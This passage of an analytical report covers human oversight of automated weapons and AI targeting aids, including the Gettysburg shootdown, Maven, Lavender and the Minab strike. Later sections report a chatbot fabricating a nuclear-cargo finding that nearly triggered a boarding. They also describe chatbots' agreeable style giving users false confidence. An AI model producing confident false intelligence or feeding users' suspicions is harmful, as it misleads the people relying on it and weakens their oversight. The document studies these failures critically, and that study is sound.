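The best remedy is to plant occasional errors during ordinary duty. At one error per crew each week, ten crews would together face 40 in four weeks, while a single crew would take 40 weeks. A serious drawback is that a crew that knows about planted tracks may dismiss a real missile as another test. Testers should therefore use only batteries that a neighbouring battery can cover, and the software should delete the planted track as soon as anything real approaches.

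Even testing the crew and the weapon together wouldn't reproduce combat. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends measures that account for stress, workload and fatigue. It also acknowledges that its methods rely on people responding fairly predictably, which they may not do under stress, and that measures for teams of humans and autonomous systems aren't yet mature.

### When an update needs a new trial

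A trial tests one version of the software. The Department of Defense manual requires the programme manager to set criteria in advance for retesting a system after it enters service. It also requires a plan for monitoring changes to the design or the environment, and lists new sensors and data feeds as reasons to re-evaluate performance. Testers must be able to detect drift, a gradual change in the data that can make a model less accurate even if nobody has changed the model. For example, a classifier may get worse when an enemy buys a new type of drone.

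The manual warns that developers can train a machine learning model several times on the same data and get a different model each time, so retraining counts as a change even when the data stay the same. Compressing a model to fit a smaller computer may also change its behaviour. In *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions*, a Naval Postgraduate School study, Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2021) concluded that AI aids bring failures that may be hard to detect, predict or prevent. They recommended continuous risk analysis as developers design, build and deploy the aids.

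A reasonable rule is to repeat crew trials only when an update changes what operators see, what a command does, or which mistakes the machine makes. A programme can easily overlook a change in the machine's mistakes. Suppose an old classifier confused helicopters with drones, and its crews learned to distrust it about helicopters. A new version makes half as many mistakes, but most of them now involve descending jets, and the crews have learned to trust it about jets. The crews would then catch fewer errors even though the classifier's accuracy had improved.

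Frequent updates also reduce the test evidence for each version. A programme that runs 300 clean trials a month and releases a new model every month can never support a claim stronger than "below 1 per cent" for the failure rate of the version in service, unless it can show that results from earlier versions still apply.

Waiting for trials can also do harm, as the delayed patch at Dhahran shows. For an urgent fix, a programme could replay recorded tracks through the new version overnight, run a one-day crew trial, and restrict the weapon's automatic mode until the full trial is done, if crews can manage without that mode. The manual also calls for a way to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if problems appear.

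The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, until methods for testing them mature. The autonomous-systems guidebook leaves out decision aids that don't physically act, such as software that only recommends targets. Testers of that software would more naturally turn to a companion volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025).

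### The argument over late testing

American weapons programmes have traditionally fixed the requirements, then designed and built the system, and tested it with operators near the end. Hawley calls this an "irreversible waterfall". By the time soldiers test the console, there is rarely time or money to redesign it, and programme offices mostly measure themselves on schedule and spending.

*Machine Failing* makes the same criticism with evidence from several accidents. It cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions that mattered for safety were made at the concept stage. It also describes how Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the mid-1970s and had served on ships with its predecessors, argued for a display showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, and ended up screaming at his boss about it. Jaffe recalled that the Navy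 reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. His account is a recollection from decades later, but it is documented that Vincennes went to the Persian Gulf without the display.

The traditional order has some merit. *Machine Failing* accepts that it may suit hardware, whose faults are easier to predict, and that even operators who join early can't foresee every use of a system. Hawley admits that specialists in human performance give better advice once a prototype exists. A defender could add that late tests use something close to the finished weapon, whereas each redesign makes earlier trial results less relevant.

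That argument supports measuring error rates late, but it gives little reason to keep crews away until then, because finding a confusing command doesn't take 3,000 trials. A few operators with a mock-up console could discover in an afternoon that "ready" fires a missile in automatic mode, early enough that fixing the problem means editing a document. The 2025 guidebook recommends iterative testing throughout development, although it is guidance and not a directive.

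Someone must also be able to act on the results of early testing. The General Accounting Office found that the Army had gone ahead with producing an earlier version of Patriot even though tests had identified major problems. An assessor should therefore check who can delay production after a bad trial and whether the contract sets aside money for any redesign.

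## Training crews and running the watch

A programme that can't afford to redesign a weapon after a bad trial can still promise to train its crews better. Hawley reviewed 20 years of reports on Patriot and found that the Army most often played down problems with operators' performance by classing them as training issues to fix later, which it then mostly didn't do.

Better training could have helped, but supervising an automatic weapon is an unusual skill that ordinary duty does little to teach and can erode.

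### Why routine duty is poor practice

An operator who supervises a battery mostly practises watching it work, unlike a gunner who aims by hand and practises aiming with every shot. The job is hardest when the computer makes a mistake after hours of normal operation, and the operator has to notice, work out what is happening and overrule it in time. According to Hawley, this takes deep knowledge of the system, including how its rules lead to its actions. He calls it a myth that more automation reduces the need for expertise.

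Staying vigilant for long periods is hard, stressful mental work, and people do it badly. Operators who have handed a task to a machine are slower to detect problems and slower to take over. They can also lose the skill to do the task themselves, as pilots can when they rely too much on automated flight controls.

Routine duty also gives operators few computer errors to learn from. If a battery's computer labeled a friendly aircraft hostile once in every 1,000 hours, an operator who spent 1,500 hours a year at the console would see one or two false labels a year. An hour a week in a simulator, with two planted errors in each session, would provide about 100. Hawley warns, though, that it is difficult to train people for extreme situations, so simulators are weakest where operators most need them.

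### The general's question

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, emailed the Army Research Laboratory's representative there. He asked how to get operators to be vigilant at the right moment when the job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the 2003 Iraq war had destroyed friendly aircraft. Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewing people at Fort Bliss and watching crews train.

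Vane suspected that operators weren't paying attention and trusted the machine absolutely. The team agreed that the crews trusted it too much, but concluded that they had done what the Army taught them. Instructors taught air battles much as they taught equipment setup, as a series of steps to master. Units tested crews on those steps, and commanders took a pass as proof that a crew was ready for combat. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the "rote drills" and called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

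Drills usually start from the computer's label, so if the label is wrong, a well-drilled crew will follow the wrong procedure quickly and accurately.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had also cut training and the experience level of its crews, and it tended to put inexperienced people in key posts and then move them on. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley cites research finding that it takes several years of full-time work just to become a competent journeyman, and says the Army's personnel system made it hard to keep people in one job that long.

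Turnover can leave a crew with very few competent operators. Suppose operators need three years to become competent and leave after three and a half. If they arrive at a steady rate, only one in seven is competent at any time. Keeping them for five years would raise that share to two in five. If they still left after three and a half years but better training made them competent in two, it would rise to three in seven.

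### What the Army changed

The team recommended giving operators more effective control and developing real expertise in crews. The Army made more progress on control. It added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. This replaced the practice of putting launchers on standby, which had failed on 2 April 2003. With Weapon Safe on, an order to ready the launchers should no longer be enough to fire one.

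Training proved harder to change. From autumn 2005 the team watched a unit prepare for the 2006 test of new Patriot software and the new command centre. The unit completed its training events, but its crews didn't reach their performance objectives. During the test, planners rewrote many events to work around what the crews couldn't do. The Army Evaluation Center concluded that the new software required more of operators than the Army's training standard provided.

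Hawley reports that the request to release the software nevertheless mostly ignored these problems, partly for administrative reasons. When a test reveals a fault in the equipment, the programme manager has to submit a "get well" plan, and an independent evaluator monitors the plan. But the commands responsible for training don't have to respond to faults in training, and in this case the evaluator judged that it had no authority to make them. An assessor who finds that crews can't operate a weapon properly should therefore ask who is obliged to respond.

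The team also demonstrated what better training might look like. Crew members from an operational unit worked with expert instructors on stand-alone simulators, using "deliberate practice", or repeated work on difficult cases with feedback. Hawley says the results were positive. Units could then buy the equipment, but by 2011 there had been little follow-up on the teaching method, which his team considered the most important part. Without that method, crews may just use the simulators to rehearse the old drills.

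By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and taught trainees to question the computer's labels. Hawley still found that training was too short and that operators left before they became truly proficient. He led the work and wanted the Army to adopt more of it, so he isn't a neutral judge. But according to Armed Forces Journal, the Pentagon's director of operational testing reached a similar conclusion about the shortage of expertise after a later Patriot test.

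### Letting trainees see the machine fail

Telling crews that the machine makes mistakes would be the simplest way to reduce overtrust, but in Skitka's experiments neither that warning nor training about automation bias eliminated it.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested whether seeing an aid fail works better than hearing that it can. Twenty-four people ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. Some experienced a few of the aid's failures during training, while the others were only told that failures were possible. The experimenters then measured how much evidence participants checked before accepting the aid's advice.

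Participants who had seen the aid fail checked significantly more, although still not always enough. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to have checked least. This small laboratory study can't show whether the benefit would last through six months of quiet watches. It does support planting errors in training as well as in trials, provided instructors mix them with correct alerts.

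A specific warning, such as "our IFF has been dropping replies since noon", is much more useful than a general one because operators then know which evidence to discount. The outgoing watch is usually best placed to give one, but on USS Gettysburg the incoming watch didn't get such a warning.

### How Gettysburg came to fire on its own side's jets

Early on 22 December 2024 in the Red Sea (11:25 p.m. Greenwich time on 21 December), the cruiser Gettysburg fired a missile at an American F/A-18 that was preparing to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman. About a minute later it fired at a second F/A-18. The two aviators in the first jet ejected just before the missile hit, and a rescue crew recovered them. The Navy published its investigation in December 2025 with many passages blacked out, so the details come largely from journalists who read the released version.

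Gettysburg was responsible for the carrier group's air defence, but TWZ reports that it had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and took no part in planning that day's strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen. The group's joint training had also been rushed. One official told investigators that he would have liked a group exercise longer than two days, with time to find out what didn't work and try something else.

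According to Air Force Times, the briefing on how the carrier's aircraft would help with air defence that night lacked full approval and didn't reach every unit. The Houthis then responded to the strikes sooner than the Navy expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that this surprised him, and he had called his superiors with concerns.

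An official told TWZ that in the hours before the shootdown the group had destroyed two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and had reports of more drones in the air. According to Business Insider, there was also some confusion over whether the attack had ended, and investigators noted that fatigue may have played a part.

### What the new watch didn't know

Gettysburg had two main electronic ways of recognising friendly aircraft, and both were unreliable. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had performed poorly for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening. The IFF equipment sometimes showed out-of-date replies and sometimes failed to display encrypted military replies, known as Mode 5. The crew had also reduced the ship's radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the shots. The radar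 plane overhead was having trouble with its radar.

According to The Washington Times (2025), the shootdown happened while a wave of F/A-18s was returning to the carrier. The watch in Gettysburg's combat information centre changed during that return. The newspaper reports that the new operators didn't know about the IFF fault and saw the returning jets as unknown contacts, although "multiple data points" should have shown they were friendly. People on the ship also believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

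An example shows how much those two gaps in knowledge could matter. Suppose an unknown track is equally likely to be a friendly jet or a missile, and that working IFF equipment shows a reply from 98 per cent of friendly jets. If no reply appears, the chance that the track is friendly falls to about 2 per cent:

0.5 × 0.02 / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.02

If the equipment is faulty and shows only 40 per cent of friendly replies, the same blank screen leaves a 38 per cent chance that the track is friendly:

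0.5 × 0.60 / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.38

If the operators also know that several jets are still on their way home, they might start by thinking that nine in ten such tracks are friendly. The chance is then 84 per cent, even with no reply:

0.9 × 0.60 / (0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.84

The numbers are invented, but they show how two facts from the previous watch could change a crew's assessment of a contact from apparent missile to probable friend while the display stays the same.

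Station HYPO's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* claims that the ship's missile system automatically sends an IFF query before any shot and won't fire if it gets a positive Mode 5 reply. The other accounts don't mention this safeguard. If it exists, a fault that hides replies could disable it while the crew is relying on it. Worse, an operator might take the system's readiness to fire as confirmation that no friendly aircraft had replied.

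The crew can't be blamed for the whole IFF problem. A Navy official told TWZ that the related software fault affected other ships too. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million fixing deficiencies in the Aegis system and started 15 training initiatives, but it's too early to say how much these have helped.

### Who decided to fire

The captain decided to engage. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) quotes the investigators' conclusion that his decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent". Public accounts don't identify the combat system's mode or the person who entered the firing command, but nothing in them suggests that the ship fired by itself. The crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but didn't fire at it, which would fit a system that needed a command to fire.

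The shootdown was therefore a deliberate attack on a misidentified target, and the division of authority between captain and machine wasn't the problem. However, investigators found that the crew relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. That looks like automation bias, but the public accounts don't show which data each operator looked at, so it's unclear whether it was the weak or the strong kind.

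Investigators also found that the captain had "low situational awareness". He knew something was approaching but was wrong about what it was and where it was going. The investigators acknowledged that earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had constrained him, and said his team was unable to help him recover his understanding. A captain can't check every track personally during an attack, so he depends on others, who in this case included a new watch with false beliefs about its own equipment.

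The Navy's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), cites a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake. Breaking Defense says that people throughout the chain of command failed to spot warning signs or voice concerns. The "possible COMAIR" warning on Vincennes showed that speaking up isn't enough unless someone checks the warning.

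Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times says the Navy relieved him. The Washington Times says he left after a standard two-year tour and that the published report doesn't state whether the Navy fired him.

### The calls to stop

The carrier group had its first sign of trouble at 11:25, when its legal adviser noticed friendly symbols on a track that the group had taken for an enemy missile. Someone then said "Stop shooting at us" over the radio.

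The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for a suspected friendly-fire incident. But according to Air Force Times, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire, cease fire or break off an engagement for almost five minutes. TWZ adds that people ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire. The two launches were about a minute apart, so preventing the second meant recognising the mistake and getting an order to the person firing within that minute.

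The second jet's crew escaped by accelerating, and perhaps by luck. They saw the missile's motor burn out before the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind them and exploded in the water. The Washington Times says the missile "deactivated before impact", which could suggest that someone aborted it, but none of the accounts mentions an abort.

A group could make such calls more effective by agreeing to stop new launches at any suspicion of friendly fire, before discussing it. This could delay the defence against real missiles arriving at the same time. A pilot under fire also doesn't know which track number the ship has given him, so the ship can't tell from "stop shooting at us" which track to spare. As a compromise, the group could hold fire for 30 seconds on every track in the area where aircraft are returning, except those that two independent sources show to be missiles. That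 would protect most returning jets, but it would also give an enemy a reason to send missiles in behind them.

### A handover checklist

The incoming watch needs to know the weapon's mode, any faults, which friendly aircraft to expect, who may fire and who can stop a shot. Gettysburg provides good evidence for only some of these items.

| Item | Example from the outgoing watch | How the incoming watch checks | Support from Gettysburg |
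|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | "Semi-automatic for aircraft, automatic for missiles" | Read the mode on the console and state what happens if nobody acts | None, since the mode isn't public. The 2003 F/A-18 shootdown supports it |
| Faults | "IFF isn't showing encrypted replies" | Query an aircraft that is definitely friendly | Strong: the new operators didn't know about the fault |
| Friendly aircraft expected | "Twelve launched, nine landed, three still out" | Ask the carrier for its count | Strong: people believed every jet had landed |
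| Who may fire | "The captain, and nobody else tonight" | Name the person aloud | Weak: the captain's authority was clear |
| Who can stop a shot | "Anyone, on this circuit, using this word" | Make a test call | Strong: calls to stop were late or ineffective |

The third column matters most, because the outgoing watch can pass on only what it knows. Gettysburg's crew hadn't properly reported the system failures up the chain of command, so in a spoken handover the outgoing watch could have passed on the false belief that IFF was working. Querying an aircraft already on the carrier's deck, with its IFF equipment on, might have exposed the fault.

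The count of aircraft is almost as useful and doesn't require working IFF. If the carrier has three jets still to land and the screen shows one friendly track and two unknown ones heading for the carrier, the unknown tracks are probably the other two jets. The count must be current, because if a jet has crashed or diverted to an airfield, the crew could mistake a real missile for it.

A ship could avoid changing the watch while aircraft are returning, or have both watches stay for 15 minutes at the handover. Either would keep tired people at work longer, so a captain would have to weigh their fatigue against the new watch's lack of context. Overlapping the watches seems better in most cases, because the people who know about the faults are still in the room while a fresh crew takes over the consoles.

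Crews can also learn to recite a checklist without thinking, just as Patriot crews did with their drills. The aircraft count helps prevent this because the answer changes every time. In training, an instructor could have the outgoing watch leave out a fault and see whether the incoming watch finds it. A perfect handover would have removed two of the main reasons for thinking the jets were missiles, but it might not have prevented the shootdown, since the crew had other evidence that the jets were friendly and didn't use it.

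### What high-reliability organisations do

Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe use the term high-reliability organisations for those that do dangerous and complicated work for years with few serious accidents. People in these organisations stay wary even when everything seems to be going well, pay close attention to details, and try to catch small errors before they grow. Hawley gives air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks as examples, and says that Patriot units didn't qualify in 2003 and still didn't in 2017.

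The Army grew more confident in Patriot after the 1991 war. In Gettysburg's group, repeated IFF failures went largely unaddressed. A warier organisation would have treated each failure as a warning about the next engagement and made sure every watch knew about it. It would also have expected junior operators to challenge the captain, and had them practise this often so that they weren't doing it for the first time under attack.

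The Truman lost two more F/A-18s the following spring, even though researchers hold up carrier flight decks like hers as models of reliability. U.S. Fleet Forces Command attributes one loss to a brake failure made worse by poor communication between the bridge and the aircraft handlers, and lists inadequate maintenance and training among the factors in the other.

Hawley is doubtful about how much organisations can achieve. He describes shootdowns like those of 2003 as "normal accidents", Charles Perrow's term for failures that complex systems inevitably produce because their parts interact in unexpected ways. On this view, good crews make accidents rarer but can't eliminate them. Wariness is also hard to sustain, and several high-reliability organisations had to build their own subcultures, which often put them at odds with their parent organisations.

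Gettysburg's problems interacted, but people knew about the failing IFF, the unreliable data link and the lack of joint training before the ship fired. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the investigation, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the group. Any one of the faults might have been acceptable for a night. A fleet could assign one officer to assess the combined risk of such faults each day, with the authority to require a second source of identification before a ship fires at an unknown aircraft.

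## Approving targets that AI has selected

The watch on Gettysburg had a handful of tracks to judge, but an officer who approves air strikes on land may get hundreds of proposed targets in a day, because software can search far more satellite pictures and intercepted messages than people can. This decision-support software does not fire weapons, so every strike still needs human consent. This division of authority is safe on paper, but in practice authority moves towards the machine whenever the person approving has too little time or evidence to reach a different answer.

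Palantir's Maven Smart System is the main American example. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that during the 2026 war with Iran, AI tools such as Anthropic's Claude searched satellite and signals data and flagged potential targets for commanders. The US military maintains that commanders always make the final decision.

### How long each proposal gets

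Suppose three reviewers work a 12-hour shift and must approve or reject every target the software proposes. Together they have 36 hours, or 2,160 minutes.

| | 200 proposals | 2,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each, working without a break | about 11 min | about 65 s |
| With two hours of breaks per reviewer | 9 min | 54 s |
| Without breaks, if two people must review each target | about 5 min each | about 32 s each |

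Requiring a second signature without adding staff halves the time each reviewer has for a proposal, even though the rule sounds stricter. These times are also averages, and reviewers have less when many proposals arrive at once. Even on a day with only 200 proposals, if 100 arrive in the hour after a satellite pass, three reviewers working separately have to finish each one in 108 seconds to keep up.

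Whether 11 minutes is enough depends on what the reviewer has to check. For a building, a reviewer might need two minutes to find out when the picture was taken, three to compare it with a newer one, two to search the list of schools and hospitals, and three to look for people nearby. These checks would take ten minutes in total, and a reviewer with 65 seconds couldn't finish any of them.

The number of wrong approvals therefore grows much faster than the number of proposals. If 10 per cent of proposals are wrong, a batch of 200 contains 20 wrong targets. Reviewers who have 11 minutes for each target and catch 80 per cent of the mistakes would approve 4 of them. A batch of 2,000 contains 200 wrong targets, and reviewers who have 65 seconds for each target and catch only 30 per cent of the mistakes would approve 140. Wrong approvals would increase 35 times when proposals increase 10 times,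 even with no change in the software's accuracy.

Real volumes may be higher still. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson puts Maven's capacity at around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 a day afterwards. Reviewing 5,000 targets a day for ten minutes each would take about 35 reviewers on duty at all times. The military may not need to approve every target Maven processes, so an assessor should ask how many need approval.

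### What Israeli officers said about Gaza

The most direct public claims about review times concern Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected members of Hamas. The Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published them in April 2024, citing six anonymous intelligence officers who had served in the war. By their account, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, the three reviewers in the example could approve 6,480 targets in a shift.

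*Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats two of the magazine's findings, that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" and that the system was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. The officers said the error rate came from a manual check of a few hundred names. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, though the army didn't attack everyone listed. Checking a target's sex would catch very few of those mistakes, because any man with a militant's name or old phone would pass.

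The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require an analyst to examine each target independently.

The military's denial and the officers' account conflict over what Lavender does, but they conflict less over the reviews than they seem to. The military described what its rules require, while the officers described what they did. A rule requiring an independent examination is compatible with an examination that took 20 seconds. The officers had first-hand knowledge, but they are anonymous, and one person's habits may not have been typical. Computer logs showing how long each file stayed open and what the reviewer looked at would settle the question. The officers' claims are serious enough to justify asking for such logs, but too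 weak to be used to estimate an average review time for the Israeli military as a whole.

### The school in Minab

In late February 2026, on the first day of the war with Iran, American strikes hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The role of AI in the strikes is not well established, because the Pentagon still had not released its investigation in late October.

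Bloomberg's account of the investigation, carried by The Straits Times, lists flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI as contributing causes. A Los Angeles Times report, cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, puts more weight on two ordinary failures: others missed an intelligence analyst's note that the building was a school, and the military's databases didn't exchange information.

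Others reject the emphasis on AI. In March, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) presents his view alongside Bloomberg's report that Maven had recommended the site.

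These accounts could all be true. A person could have given final approval to a target that software recommended from an old picture, while the note that would have stopped the strike sat in another database. For a designer, what the approver could see then matters more than whether to blame the human or the AI. If the screen showed neither the picture's date nor any sign of the note, the approver could have spent 11 minutes on the file and still approved the strike.

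Old data can make a large target list dangerous even if each entry was once correct. If 2 per cent of buildings change their use each year and the pictures are five years old, about 10 per cent of the entries are out of date, or nearly 100 in a list of 1,000. Few of those buildings will have become schools, but nobody can tell which ones have without looking again.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. The targets may have been approved more slowly than that, because planners can prepare a list long before a war. But Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates during those 24 hours, which suggests that some of the checking was hurried.

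Keating reports that Palantir has since changed Maven to review its underlying intelligence again before recommending a target. This should help when a newer picture is already in the system, but it won't help with a note in a database that Maven can't read.

### The report about a Chinese ship

An AI error can also reach commanders without passing through a targeting system. Lillis and Cohen (2026) described such a case for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In the spring, an intelligence report that circulated across the US military falsely warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

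An analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, which had come from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. CNN couldn't establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

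Four people told CNN that the military then prepared to intercept the ship, and two of them said armed personnel were getting ready to board. Aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely and found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The ship's actual cargo remains unknown.

People caught the error, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that software did. It is less certain who those people were. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* credits "more experienced analysts", but other accounts of CNN's story mention only officials. According to Keating, CNN didn't explain exactly how they discovered the error, so it is unclear whether a routine check worked or somebody happened to be suspicious.

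The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story. According to NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China*, it didn't answer CNN, and US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, didn't respond to a request for comment. A defence official later told The Daily Beast that the department doesn't comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to "rigorous verification" (*Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). Three senior Democratic senators have asked inspectors general to investigate this case and Minab, but Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* points out that the senators' material doesn't independently establish either failure. For now the story rests on one news organisation's anonymous sources, who agree on the main events.

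If they are right, the second use of AI did as much damage as the first. A chatbot's answer is recognizable as one, but once the analyst had put it into the standard format, readers had no obvious reason to treat it differently from a report a person had written from the original intercepts. The officers who planned the boarding approved an AI's conclusion without knowing it. A label on each AI-derived claim, with a link to the manifest or intercept behind it, would have shown them what to check.

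Officials also had time to stop the operation after it had begun, because a ship takes days to cross an ocean and a boarding party needs time to assemble and reach it. If the same report had led to a missile strike, they might have had only minutes. Catching one error under such favorable conditions is weak evidence that human review will catch the next, particularly since one of CNN's sources said that similar AI errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community.

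### Drones that finish an attack by themselves

A reviewer who approves a building as a target can withdraw the approval before the aircraft arrives, but the operators of some drones lose the ability to call off an attack seconds after choosing the target. The Cipher Brief reports that fully autonomous weapons remain rare in Ukraine and that attack drones mostly use autonomy for limited jobs, such as steering through jamming or guiding the final approach. Typically, the operator flies the drone by video, marks a target on the screen and hands over control. The software then keeps the marked object in the centre of the picture and steers the drone into it.

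Ukraine has strong reasons to want drones that can navigate autonomously. Jamming is worst near the target, and hills or buildings often block the radio signal as the drone descends. In a 2025 study for CSIS, a Washington research institute, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an operator needs one or two drones for each hit instead of about seven. Fewer flights also expose operators to less danger, and one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week.

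When a drone operator authorises an attack on one object, such as a particular truck, the authorisation doesn't cover the truck beside it. If smoke hides the first truck and the software locks on to the second, the drone carries out an unintended engagement, even though a person chose a target and the software steered accurately. Patriot missiles have the same weakness, since the seeker can find a different aircraft from the one the crew selected.

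An approval for the final approach usually covers only a short time. A drone at 100 km/h covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, during which a passer-by may walk 25 metres and end up next to the targeted truck. If people enter the danger area once every 30 minutes on average, the chance that somebody enters during those 18 seconds is about 1 per cent. For a drone that circles for 20 minutes before it attacks, the chance is about 49 per cent. The software will usually fail to detect such a person, because a program that tracks a truck doesn't necessarily look for people.

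While the video link works, the operator can watch for such changes and break off the attack, if the controls still allow it after the handover. Nobody can do this once the link fails, which is the situation automated guidance was built for. An assessor can test a claim that the operator "can abort at any time" by asking for a demonstration with the radio switched off.

The problem is bigger when a drone loses its link before anyone has marked a target. If it flies home or comes down in an empty field, it stays within the authority the operator gave it. If it searches for anything that looks like a tank and attacks, the software has chosen the target, and Directive 3000.09 would class the drone as an autonomous weapon. The two kinds of drone might look identical, and a software change could turn one into the other.

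### Is approval just delegation under another name?

Critics think that formal approval can hide how far commanders have handed the decision to software. Keeping a person in the loop lets a military say that humans decide, even though there are so many targets that those humans mostly agree with the software. One of CNN's sources, quoted in The Daily Beast, complained that there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or attacks on friendly forces.

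More time wouldn't necessarily solve this, since people who over-rely on a machine may not read evidence that contradicts it. Chatbots may make this over-reliance worse. Defense One (2026) reports that researchers at the Wharton business school found people relying on an AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that the agreeable way chatbots talk gives users false confidence. A classifier shows everyone the same label, but an analyst who already suspects smuggling can keep asking a chatbot about it until the answers support that suspicion.

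Defenders of these systems point out that commanders have always delegated. A general who signs a list of 50 targets hasn't examined every photograph and relies on a staff who did. But a good staff officer also tells the general when a picture is old or a second source is shaky. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers never explained such doubts, with or without AI. She thought AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from. Delegating to software is therefore defensible to the extent that the software flags problems with its data as a good officer would.

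Defenders also point out that software can be more consistent than people. It applies the same criteria at any hour, and engineers can rerun it on old cases to find its errors, which they can't do with a person. But if the software misreads one type of building, it will get every building of that type wrong, while an analyst with the same fault will get only a few files wrong. Consistency is therefore an advantage only if somebody looks for such faults and corrects them.

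People without AI also attack the wrong targets. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009, when Ramos commanded a US Army Ranger platoon. Twenty hours in, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. He authorised his men to shoot, and they wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still opposes letting a machine decide whether to shoot in close ground combat, because he doubts that it can judge people's intentions.

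His case is better evidence for using software to find reasons against an attack than for using it to propose one. All his sources agreed, so another recommendation to fire would only have made him more confident. A tool that compared the planned target with the positions of friendly troops could have given him a reason to wait.

The comparison between aided and unaided humans also has to count targets as well as error rates. Suppose that a staff without software gets 15 per cent of its targets wrong and a staff with software gets 10 per cent wrong. If the first staff approves 200 targets and the second approves 2,000, they make 30 and 200 mistakes respectively. The software has improved accuracy, but many more wrong targets have been approved. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on what the additional 1,630 correct strikes achieve. If they hit only empty sheds, they save no lives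 to set against the 170 additional mistakes.

Defenders of the targeting software are right that human involvement doesn't guarantee accuracy, and banning the software would leave reviewers with the same intelligence and fewer ways to search it. The critics have the better argument about volume. Using the software to check the same 200 targets more carefully improves accuracy, but a military that uses it to approve 2,000 with the same staff gives up most of the human review.

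### What would make the approval mean something

Four limits could keep the decision with the reviewer or operator, but each of them can fail.

| Limit | Problem it addresses | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on proposals per reviewer | Approvals too fast for any real check | The software's ranking decides which targets people see |
| Independent evidence | One bad source that everybody repeats | The "second source" copies the first |
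| Approvals that expire | A scene that has changed since the decision | Reviewers renew approvals without looking |
| A safe default when the link fails | An attack that nobody can stop | The enemy jams every drone |

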